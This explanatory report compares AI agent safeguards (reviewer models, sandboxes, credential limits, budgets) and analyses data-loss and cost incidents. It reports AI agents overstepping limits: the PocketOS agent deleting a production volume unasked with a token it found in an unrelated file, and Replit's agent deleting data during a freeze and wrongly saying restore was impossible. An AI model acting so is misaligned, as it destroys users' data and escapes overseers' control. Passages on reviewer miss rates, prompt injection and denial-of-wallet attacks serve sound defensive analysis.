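In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In an earlier version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation, Enterprise customers still started in manual mode. In the late-2026 documentation, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode, as do unattended runs that don't specify a mode.

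Despite the wider default, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. In its March post, the company called auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully approve each action.

Willison remains unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection, because they can give different answers to the same question. That is a strong reason to use a deny rule or a restricted credential for an action that must never happen. It does little to favor manual approval, since a person clicking through prompts is no more predictable.

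### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies on a sandbox first and a reviewer second. The agent can read files, edit them in certain folders and run local commands without asking. When it needs to do something outside those limits, a separate model decides whether to let it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
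- 713 went to the reviewer, which approved them.
- 7 went to the reviewer, which refused them. In four cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. With Auto-review, they had three interruptions.

The two companies give their reviewers different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results as well as the user's messages and the proposed action. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

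| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that skip review | Reads, edits inside the project, calls covered by narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox and the user's policy already permit |
| Agent's own messages | Hidden | Visible, except for private reasoning |
| Tool results | Hidden, apart from selected context | Relevant results visible |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

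The Codex reviewer could see that a search had returned two people named M. Keller, which would help it recognise an honest mistake. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written and explanations that the agent may have slanted. Neither company has published a direct comparison of the two designs.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved. It refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and missed 9.7%. That looks better than the 17% miss rate of Anthropic's auto mode, but Anthropic used different cases, taken from real sessions. The reviewer also refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving outside code, stolen secrets or uploads. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let these cases through mostly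 because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

A Codex user who wants to overrule a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which receives the approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

OpenAI lists four main targets for the reviewer: sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security, and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. As in Anthropic's published rules, spending isn't among them.

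The reviewer also never checks a call that stays within the permitted limits. For example, a deletion inside a folder the agent may edit runs without review. For outside tools, the limits can depend on the labels the tools' authors chose. If the support firm ran its assistant through Codex in "writes" mode, `delete_account` would go to the reviewer, while `run_market_search` and `get_invoices`, both correctly labelled read-only, would run without review.

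## Destructive actions: would review or a system limit have prevented the recorded losses?

When a deletion skips review, only the system around the agent can stop it. Review can also miss a harmful deletion, since Anthropic's reviewer model missed about one in six real overeager actions and tired people miss more. If the agent's database login lacks permission to delete, the database blocks the deletion regardless of the agent's reasons or a reviewer's judgement.

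Instructions to the agent are weaker still, because nothing forces a model to follow them. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software firm run by Jer Crane. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". He argues that enforcement belongs in the credentials and in the software that carries out deletions.

### Limits that stop or undo a deletion

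A narrow credential restricts what an agent can reach. Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, issues several kinds of access tokens, which are strings that a program presents in place of a password. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account token opens everything the customer has, a workspace token opens one workspace, and a project token opens one project or a single environment within it. An environment is a separate copy of a system, such as production, which customers use, or staging, which developers use for tests.

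Separate environments keep an agent's experiments away from live data. On the app-building platform Replit, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, while the published app uses a separate one. According to Replit, the agent can still inspect most apps' live data through a read-only copy. Similarly, *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the database company Supabase that lets an agent search a project's logs but not change them.

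Delayed deletion lets the call go ahead but postpones the permanent loss. When a customer deletes a disk in Railway's dashboard, Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later, and the customer can cancel it before then. The code Abdelwahab published to explain the feature uses the delay by default.

A backup helps only if the call that destroys the original can't also destroy the backup. A backup is safest when it is stored separately from the original, under a credential the agent doesn't have.

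A dry run lists what a command would change without changing anything. Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure, does this with `terraform plan`. Running `terraform apply` then makes the changes. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes for the user to inspect before deploying them. A dry run prevents a loss only if someone reads the list, so it supports review but can't replace a system limit.

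### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss to 24 April. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes the sequence as follows:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it found that its credentials didn't match.
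2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request, containing the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.
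5. Railway deleted the production volume, along with the backups stored in it. This took nine seconds.

Abdelwahab confirms the request, the token and the immediate deletion. Crane's account is the only source for the task and for the agent's instructions.

Those instructions included a rule against destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. Crane also published the agent's written explanation, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. He treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model that explains itself afterwards may just produce a plausible story.

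Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that customers couldn't restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. Both could be partly right, because the three kinds of token Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects and environments they give access to, but not in which operations they permit. If Crane needed to manage domains in production, even a token restricted to that environment might have been able to delete the production volume.

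### What PocketOS recovered

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. People were arriving to collect cars and his customers had no record of the bookings, so he spent the next day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest.

Some accounts describe the incident at that stage. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, lists "significant data loss".

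Both parties later said that Railway had restored the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab says that the customer has "all their data" back. Crane's confirmation is especially useful because he had publicly blamed Railway and contacted lawyers. PocketOS therefore seems to have been seriously disrupted but not to have lost its database permanently. Neither Abdelwahab nor Leib explains how PocketOS combined the recovered data with bookings made in the meantime.

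Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site backups even for customers who haven't configured any. However, after an outage in May 2026, Railway's support bot told another customer that the company had no internal snapshots unless the customer had enabled backups (forum thread *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*). The bot may have been wrong, but a firm shouldn't count on its provider having a spare copy.

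Railway's dashboard already had the limit that would have helped most, a 48-hour period in which a customer could undo the deletion of a volume. The agent deleted the volume through an older route, which acted immediately because automated scripts had long relied on that behaviour. A reviewer who knew only the dashboard could have rated the deletion reversible. Railway has since added the delay to the older route and to the deletion of backups.

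### Four other losses

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

Lemkin said, according to SaaStr, that he had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him he couldn't restore an earlier version, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. According to TechTarget, Masad said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. Lemkin hadn't realised that his test and live versions shared a database.

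In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev wanted to run a new website on the same Amazon cloud infrastructure as his DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude advised keeping them separate, but he decided that a second setup wasn't worth the trouble or cost. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Grigorev forgot to supply Terraform's state file, which records what already exists, so Claude Code created duplicate resources. When he supplied the file during the cleanup, the agent ran `terraform destroy` on everything listed in it. This deleted both sites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about a day.

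Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. Terraform's dry run offered less protection than it could have. A commenter in *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), a discussion of Grigorev's own account, quotes him as saying that he let the agent run both `plan` and `apply` instead of checking the plan himself.

**A Supabase database, July 2026.** A developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), which relies on the developer's Reddit post, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma. The agent supplied the live database's address in place of the address of a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that Prisma empties before use. Prisma then reset all 22 tables. The developer recovered only part of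 the content from backups and other sources.

**48,218 files, September 2026.** Another Reddit user had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. One job was to clear out an old test folder. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the folder contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The cleanup followed them into the live project. In under two minutes, it removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to go.

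The deletion also destroyed the local Git data needed to rebuild the files, and the user had no remote copy. Both this article and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* rely on a Reddit post that the user has since deleted.

### Which check would have stopped each loss?

The table gives the most likely answer for each case. Answers marked with an asterisk are inferences, and the rest follow from what the companies or owners have said about the cause.

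| Loss | Label | Rating of the call | Person | Reviewer model | System limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No, the agent bypassed labelled tools | Probably* | Possibly* | Probably* | Yes, delayed deletion |
| Replit | Unlikely* | Probably* | Probably* | Probably* | Yes, separate databases |
| DataTalks.Club | Unlikely* | Probably* | Probably* | Possibly* | Probably, deletion protection* |
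| Supabase | Unlikely* | Possibly* | Unlikely* | Possibly* | Probably, a read-only login* |
| 48,218 files | Unlikely* | Unlikely* | Unlikely* | Possibly* | Probably, a sandbox* |

Labels perform poorly because most of these agents used a shell or sent a request directly, and a single label on a shell applies equally to every command run in it.

At PocketOS, a rating system or reviewer model could have recognised `volumeDelete` as destructive. A reviewer would also have had an earlier warning, because the agent took a token from a file unrelated to its task. Anthropic's default rules for its reviewer block that kind of search. A person might have done less well, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. If the agent had described it as a staging volume, Crane or a colleague could easily have approved the deletion.

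Lemkin would almost certainly have refused a clear request to delete his database during a freeze. A reviewer model could also have enforced the freeze if the conversation it received still included his order. After the more than 100 hours of work that SaaStr mentions, the order might have been missing. Separate databases would have protected the live data even without it.

Grigorev could have stopped `terraform destroy` by reading what it was about to remove. A reviewer model might have let it through, because he had asked for a cleanup and the model could have taken that as consent to the deletion. Anthropic found that its reviewer's misses usually came from misjudging what the user had agreed to in this way. Deletion protection, a setting that makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a resource, would probably have saved the database. It works only if the agent can't turn it off, so Grigorev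 has added protection in Terraform and in his Amazon permissions.

The Supabase command was harder to recognise because the word `diff` suggests a comparison and only a single address made the command dangerous. A client that paused every `prisma migrate` command would have stopped this one for approval, but to reject it, the developer would have needed to know that Prisma empties the shadow database and that the address belonged to production. A read-only login would have prevented the agent from resetting the tables even if everyone had missed the mistake.

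Clearing out a test folder looks even more harmless, and the user had asked for it. A reviewer model might have caught the mistake if it had known that the folder contained links to live files. A sandbox would have been more reliable if it let the agent write only to the test copy and checked each file's real location. Claude Code's undo feature would not have helped, because it covers edits made with its file tools but not deletions by shell command, according to the product documentation cited in Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

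Review would therefore have had a good chance of preventing the losses at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club, where the command was openly destructive. It would have had much less chance in the Supabase and file cases, where the agent misjudged what a routine command would affect and a reviewer could easily have made the same mistake.

Backups made the biggest difference to the outcome. PocketOS, Lemkin and Grigorev got their data back because a usable copy survived, although none of them knew beforehand that they could rely on it. The Supabase developer had partial copies and lost some content. The owner of the 48,218 files apparently had no copy to restore.

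### The costs and gaps of system limits

Limits take time and money to set up, which is why Grigorev had turned down separate infrastructure. He now pays 10% more for Amazon's cloud, according to the full title of his post-mortem, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. That is cheap compared with losing two and a half years of records, but he didn't know he would lose them when he turned down the separate infrastructure.

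A limit can also block work that the user wants done. After Replit separated its databases, an experienced developer complained in the forum thread *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production* that there was no way to change the type of a field in a live database and convert the existing data. If a firm responds to such cases by giving its agent a broad credential for one job, the limit is gone until someone remembers to restore it.

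Even a well-designed limit blocks deletions the user wants along with those they don't. A login without delete permission can't remove the wrong employee's account, but it also can't remove the account of someone who has left. Separate databases don't solve this problem, because changes eventually have to reach production. Replit warns that publishing a database change can still cause data loss, so someone has to judge at that point whether the change is right.

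Delayed deletion avoids much of this problem because wanted deletions still go ahead, but it works only if somebody notices a mistake in time. Suppose the support assistant deletes the wrong M. Keller's account at six on a Friday evening. With a 48-hour delay, the account is gone by six on Sunday, before Keller returns to work and finds she can't log in. A thirty-day delay would protect her, but the firm would have to keep customers' data longer after they asked for it to be erased.

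Limits can also have gaps, which an agent may find while looking for another way to finish its task. PocketOS's agent couldn't proceed with the credentials it had, so it used a stronger token left on the disk. Restricting an agent's credentials does little if the agent can read more powerful ones. Railway's newer connection for agents addresses this by having the user log in through a browser and issuing short-lived tokens, none of which are stored on the machine.

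Abdelwahab also writes that Railway's built-in agent holds destructive operations for the user to review. Yet according to *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo asked that agent to analyse a connection error. The user reports that it deleted a database and its disk. Nobody has confirmed the report, and it may describe an earlier version of the agent. A firm should still test a limit by trying to get around it, ideally on a copy of the data.

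### What the incident reports leave out

Five losses can't show how often agents destroy data, because nobody has counted the calls that went well, and there must be a great many. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that agents now create 60% of Supabase's new databases. If agents work on hundreds of thousands of databases without trouble, five losses could reflect a very low rate of harm.

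The number of losses is uncertain too. Sutter, in *Poll*, says he regularly hears from companies whose agents have unexpectedly deleted production data, and few firms have much reason to publicise such a mistake. The cases that become known may also be unusual, because news of a nine-second deletion followed by a written confession spreads much faster than news of an overwritten spreadsheet.

Incident databases inherit these problems and can preserve an early version of events. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that Grigorev lost two and a half years of data, although Amazon helped him restore the data. A count of permanent losses based on such entries may therefore include temporary ones.

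Prevented losses are rarely reported, because a deletion that a database refuses or a user cancels during the 48-hour delay causes no outage. The published cases therefore come mostly from setups where both review and limits were weak or missing, and they can't establish which of the two prevents more harm. Limits also look better in hindsight, because the right one is easy to name once the cause is known. To set that limit before the loss, the owner of the 48,218 files would have had to think of junctions.

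Cloud providers could supply some of the missing figures. Railway, for example, could report how many deletions its customers cancel within 48 hours, and how many of those an agent had requested.

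## Costly and rate-limited calls: can review of single calls contain a growing total?

A cloud company may be able to restore a deleted database, but a search provider has little reason to refund searches it carried out correctly. Suppose the support firm requires approval for any call that costs more than $1. Each $0.40 market search is under that limit, so a reviewer who applies the rule perfectly will still let through 500 of them, at a total cost of $200.

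Per-call approval suits large purchases better. If the assistant tries to buy a $3,000 market report, one prompt can prevent the entire loss, and the person who answers may know that the firm already owns the report. A running budget with $5,000 left for the month would allow the purchase whether or not anyone wanted it.

For small calls, a budget works better than reviewing each call. A limit of $100 per task stops the 251st search, however reasonable it looks. To enforce the limit, the client needs only the price of the call and the total so far. It doesn't have to work out whether the agent is stuck in a loop, following planted instructions or doing thorough research. The drawback is that the limit stops thorough research too.

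The firm could both require approval for any purchase over $1 and give each task a $100 budget, then ask a person whether to extend the budget when it runs out. That person would review the list of searches and decide once whether to spend another $100, instead of deciding 250 times whether to spend 40 cents.

### The cost of keeping earlier results

The search fee is only part of the cost. Each time the client sends the conversation back to the model, the model's provider charges for every token in it (here a token is a short piece of text, not an access credential). The firm therefore pays to process a search result when it arrives and again on every later model call, for as long as the client keeps the result in the conversation.

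Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, express this growth as a formula. Suppose the first input has *P* tokens, each result adds *T* tokens on average, and the client calls the model *N* times. The first call processes *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and the last *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. Adding these up gives

total input = *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*.

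With *P* = 2,000 and *T* = 1,000, ten calls process 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens. Fifty calls process 100,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,325,000 tokens, about 20 times as much input for five times as many calls. The real total is higher because the formula leaves out the model's own messages, which also stay in the conversation.

Caching lowers the price of this repetition. The provider stores the processed beginning of a conversation and charges less when the next request starts with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it costs a tenth of the normal price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. The table applies the Opus 5.5 price of $4 per million input tokens to the example and assumes that every later call reads the earlier text from the cache.

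| Model calls | Total input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.26 | $0.07 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | $5.30 | $0.51 |
| 500 | 125,750,000 | $503.00 | $27.55 |

Without caching, the 99th call has an input of 100,000 tokens and costs $0.40, as much as the search. Over 500 calls, the input would cost more than twice as much as the searches. Caching makes the input far cheaper, but the total number of tokens still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

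A slow approval step can undo some of the saving. By default, Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If the assistant waits ten minutes for someone to approve its 51st call, the cache expires and the client has to write the whole conversation to the cache again. In the example, that model call would cost about $0.26 instead of less than two cents. Developers can pay more to keep the text for an hour.

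The saving from caching also depends on the provider. In 20 test sessions with each of two providers, Zhang and colleagues found that caching cut the bill by 50.2% at Mistral but only 0.9% at Groq, where 2% of the input came from the cache.

Shortening or deleting old results can also save money, but deletion worked badly in the same study. On 12 tasks that needed earlier results, agents completed only two with each provider when the client deleted those results. When ordinary software replaced the results with short summaries, agents completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. On a related set of tasks, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising. After first reading an invoice, the support assistant could keep its number, date and amount and drop the rest.

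### Shared quotas and refused calls

One rate limit often covers many users. OpenAI sets limits for each organisation and each project within it, not for individual users. It limits both requests and tokens, and whichever limit an organisation reaches first applies. OpenAI's *Error codes* advises developers who hit a limit to check what the rest of their team is using.

At the support firm, a reviewer could approve every search by a stuck copy of the assistant because each one is harmless alone. Those searches could still use up the limit that all the copies share, leaving the other copies' customers waiting.

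A smaller limit for each user or group prevents this. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes how an organisation can limit the tokens used by a workspace, a part of its account with its own settings. If the organisation may use 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one workspace to 30,000, at least 10,000 remain for the others. The support firm could allow each copy of the assistant ten searches a minute.

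When a call exceeds a limit, the service refuses it with an error, usually numbered 429, and may include a time to wait. A client that retries at once can prolong the refusals, because OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit. OpenAI recommends waiting at least the stated time plus a short random delay, which keeps many clients from retrying at the same moment. If the service gives no time, the client should wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* gives similar advice and also recommends capping the number of retries.

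Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If a software library sends a failed request three times, the search tool runs the library three times, and the agent calls the tool three times, the provider receives 27 requests. Nextpoint's summary of Amazon's advice describes a five-layer system whose lowest layer receives 3⁵, or 243, times the normal load, and recommends retrying at only one layer. The agent may be the easiest layer to overlook, because a model can decide to call a failed tool again without any retry code.

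Review can't control most of these requests. In the example with 27 requests, the client could send the agent's three tool calls to a reviewer, but the other 24 requests come from retries inside the tool and the library.

Some refusals last much longer than a minute. Anthropic caps an organisation's monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on its standard usage tier. An organisation that reaches its cap loses access until the first day of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit. One runaway agent could therefore shut out every other user in the organisation for weeks. The refusal has the same error code as an ordinary rate-limit error but doesn't specify how long to wait, and a client that keeps retrying will keep failing. A lower spending limit on the agent's own workspace would let the organisation's other workspaces keep running.

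A rate limit is also a poor substitute for a spending limit. Anthropic charges for tokens that a model reads from the cache but, by default, doesn't count them towards the limit on input tokens per minute. An organisation with a limit of two million could process ten million input tokens a minute if 80% of them came from the cache.

Providers' spending controls have gaps too. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which only send a notification, from hard limits, which stop requests. Even a hard limit takes effect after a delay, so spending can slightly exceed it. Neither control covers searches that another company bills, so the support firm has to count those itself.

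### Paying twice for the same thing

Repeating a market search wastes forty cents, but repeating a payment can cost far more. An idempotency key lets the client retry a payment without that risk. Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, from the payment company's documentation, describes a process that works as follows:

1. The client creates a random key and sends it with the request.
2. Stripe starts the operation and saves the result under that key, whether the operation succeeds or fails.
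3. If the connection breaks, the client sends the same request with the same key.
4. Stripe returns the saved result without carrying out the operation again. If the client has changed the details of the request, Stripe returns an error.

The protection can end once a key is at least 24 hours old, because the system may then delete the key and treat a request that reuses it as new. An agent that resumes an unfinished payment after a weekend could pay a second time.

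Agents also make it easy to create the key in the wrong place. A library that creates the key can reuse it when a connection breaks. But if the model receives an error and calls the payment tool again, the tool may create a new key, and Stripe will treat the call as another payment. To prevent this, the client could store one key for each payment the user requested and attach it to every attempt at that payment. Two intended payments of the same amount would still have different keys.

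A reviewer who knows about the first attempt may notice the second, but can't tell from the conversation whether the first succeeded. With an idempotency key, the client can safely send the request again. The key doesn't limit the total, though, because 50 separate orders with 50 different keys result in 50 charges.

Stripe's keys have no effect on requests that only read data, so a paid search may need another solution. The support firm's client could save recent results and return the saved copy when the assistant repeats a query. A simple loop would then cost only the model's tokens.

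### Budgets that check too late

The simplest budget adds up the cost after each call and stops the agent once the total reaches the limit, which can let through one call too many. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared six ways to restrain an agent stuck in a retry loop, running each 30 times with a cap of $0.02. Five exceeded the cap in every run. Three of those limited the number of steps regardless of what each step cost, and two checked the cost only after a call had finished.

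Khan's own program never exceeded the cap, because it estimated the most that each call could cost and refused any call that could take the total over the cap. A four-line counter using the same estimates did equally well with a single agent. A developer with one agent therefore needs this check before each call more than the elaborate program.

An advance check can still fail when several agents share a budget. Suppose $0.50 remains, and two sub-agents (agents that a main agent starts to handle parts of its task) each want to run a $0.40 search:

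1. The first sub-agent reads the balance and finds enough for its search.
2. The second reads the same $0.50 before the client has subtracted anything.
3. Both search, for a total of $0.80, which is $0.30 over the budget.

Each sub-agent checked the balance correctly, and a reviewer who looked at either search alone would have found nothing wrong. The mistake happened because both sub-agents read the balance before either changed it. A lock prevents this by letting only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. The first sub-agent then reserves $0.40, and the client refuses the second sub-agent's search because only $0.10 is left.

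*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, distinguishes checking the balance from reserving part of it. The system reserves the maximum cost before the call and replaces it with the actual cost afterwards. If the call is known never to have started, the system releases the whole amount. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum, which may overstate the cost but protects the budget.

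Khan tested the shared-balance problem with three sub-agents, a budget of 60 units (each worth a thousandth of a cent) and calls that cost 23 units each. Without a lock, each sub-agent read a balance large enough for its call, and together they spent 69 units, exceeding the cap in all 30 runs. With proper locking, none of the 30 runs exceeded it. Khan had set the model to give nearly the same output each time, so the runs show how the fault happens but not how often it happens in practice.

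The locked version was also overcautious. It reserved 31 units for each 23-unit call, so only one of the three calls ran, although the budget could have covered two. Khan also tried giving each sub-agent its own share of the budget. Shares of 20 units were too small for a 31-unit reservation, so no calls ran. With a budget of 100 units, each share was large enough, so all three calls ran and used 69 units in total.

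*Concordat* (2026) describes agent software that uses the same kind of split. When one agent hands work to another, the software subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by assigning one to another agent. The developers fixed this in the next version, but the bug shows that a budget needs testing like any other limit.

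Estimating costs in advance is hardest for the model's own calls. Khan's default method reserved about six times the actual cost on average. The method works less well for models that reason before answering, because a provider may bill for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output doesn't cover. The support firm's paid searches are much easier to estimate, since each one has a known price of $0.40.

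### The catalogue of 63 overruns

To find out how budgets fail in practice, Khan searched the public GitHub issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects. The resulting catalogue, published in June 2026, has 110 entries drawn from reports made between 2023 and early 2026. Khan classes 63 of them as confirmed overruns. Most of the other 47 concern missing budget features that maintainers acknowledged or users requested.

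A single user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. A Claude Code user reported spending $235 in four days. Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries. Khan describes how attempts that cost a few cents each can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Requiring approval for single calls over $1 would not stop such a loop, because each attempt costs less than that.

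A second person classified the entries independently. Cohen's kappa measures how well the two raters agreed, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was high for the type of report, such as a fixed bug or a feature request, with a kappa of 0.837. For the cause of the overrun, kappa was only 0.44, so the count for retry loops is rough. The high agreement on report type doesn't directly confirm the number 63 either, because the raters' labels don't match Khan's later division into confirmed overruns and other entries.

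Khan's catalogue doesn't estimate how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had budget settings or reports of overruns, then searched them for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan didn't count the runs that stayed within budget. The sample also leaves out closed-source products, and users who lose a few dollars may not report it.

Khan checked a second group of 20 popular projects, chosen without budget-related keywords, and found possible cases in 12. This suggests that overruns aren't confined to a few badly written projects. But only one person classified these reports, and we can't infer from the number of affected projects how often runs go over budget.

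Khan also found no case in which something prevented an overrun before any user had paid. That was almost inevitable, because the cases come from bug reports and people rarely file one when a budget works.

### Denial of wallet

An attacker can also run up a victim's bill, which researchers call denial of wallet. OWASP includes such attacks in its category of unbounded consumption. In the version that Zhang and colleagues studied in September 2026, the attacker controls an outside tool that the victim's agent already uses. The tool returns long but plausible results that keep the agent working. Because the client retains these results, the victim pays to process them again on each model call.

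Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with six model families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are now old. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input to the first model call. But the most expensive attack session cost only $3.40 at list prices, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one. Of the 69 attack sessions with a listed price, 51 cost more than $0.10.

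The ratio is so large partly because each session began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens. Some harmless sessions also had high ratios, including one above 200, so a high ratio doesn't prove an attack. The cost per session is a better guide to the damage. A firm that ran 1,000 sessions a day at $3.40 each would lose $3,400 a day.

Checking the agent's answers may not reveal the problem. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a related attack on six models in a simulator. The attack increased the text a model generated for a query by up to 658 times, while the agents still completed most of their tasks. The filters and monitors in the test seldom detected it. A budget would limit the loss even if nobody recognised the attack.

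Zhang and colleagues combined limits on input size, input growth, the number of tool calls and total cost. They replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the limits stopped all of them at each of three levels of strictness. However, at the middle level, the original limit on tool calls also interrupted all 60 of the long legitimate tasks they tried. They replaced it with a rule that also considers how fast the input is growing, and the new rule interrupted none of those tasks.

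A fixed spending cap has a similar problem. It can stop useful work, and an attacker can use up the budget so that the task never finishes. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a budget that grows with progress. The budget started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 when ordinary software confirmed that the agent had reached set milestones. The agent's own claims of progress didn't count. On 24 legitimate tasks, agents finished 22 with this budget and 13 with a fixed cap of $0.10, which stopped nine tasks early.

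The comparison favours the progress-based budget, because it allowed up to 60% more spending. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have done as well on these tasks. Caching may also have affected the results. Agents under the fixed cap finished 4 of 12 tasks when that version of the test ran first, but 9 of 12 when it ran second and more of the text could already be in the cache.

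The progress-based budget should be more useful when some sessions are under attack, since an agent that reaches no milestones gets no extra money. But it needs milestones that software can check. The support firm could confirm that the assistant had found an invoice and matched it to a payment, but verifying progress in open-ended market research would be harder.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for such safeguards in 3,830 public repositories of code for MCP servers and for the connections between servers and clients. Only 71 had any visible safeguard, and none had all four kinds. The search relied on patterns in the code, so it may have missed some. It is also a poor measure of how many agents have a budget, because it covered the server side and Zhang and colleagues argue that the client should enforce the budget. A client can have a strict budget even if none of its servers does. The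 support firm should therefore put the limit in its own client and not expect a tool's author to have provided one.

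## Tenant-scoped access: can a reviewer tell whose data is being touched?

The client can enforce a budget without the user's identity, but it needs that identity to decide whether to allow `get_invoices(company_id=4182)`, and the call doesn't include it. The call is read-only, cheap and well formed whether or not the user has a right to see the invoices.

Web services have long had the same problem. They authenticate a caller by establishing who it is, and authorise a request by deciding whether that caller may make it. *AuthProbe* (2026), which looks for authorisation faults in recruitment software, describes a service that takes an identifier from the caller and acts on it without checking the caller's right to that object. OWASP ranks this fault, broken object-level authorisation, first on its separate list of risks to web interfaces. An attacker can exploit it just by changing a number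 in an otherwise normal request. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) therefore argues that the important question is whether this person may perform this action on this object at this time, and that it matters little whether the request looks unusual.

### Why the customer's approval isn't enough

Suppose an employee of company 2207 asks for company 4182's invoices, and the client prompts her to approve the call. She will probably approve it because she wants the invoices, but her authority over her own account doesn't extend to another company's data.

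A member of the support firm's staff could refuse the call only after finding out which company the customer works for, and a reviewer model would need the same information. If the customer belongs to just one company, no reviewer is needed once the client has that information, because ordinary software can instantly compare the two company numbers.

### The confused deputy

The classic account of this problem dates from 1988. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run:

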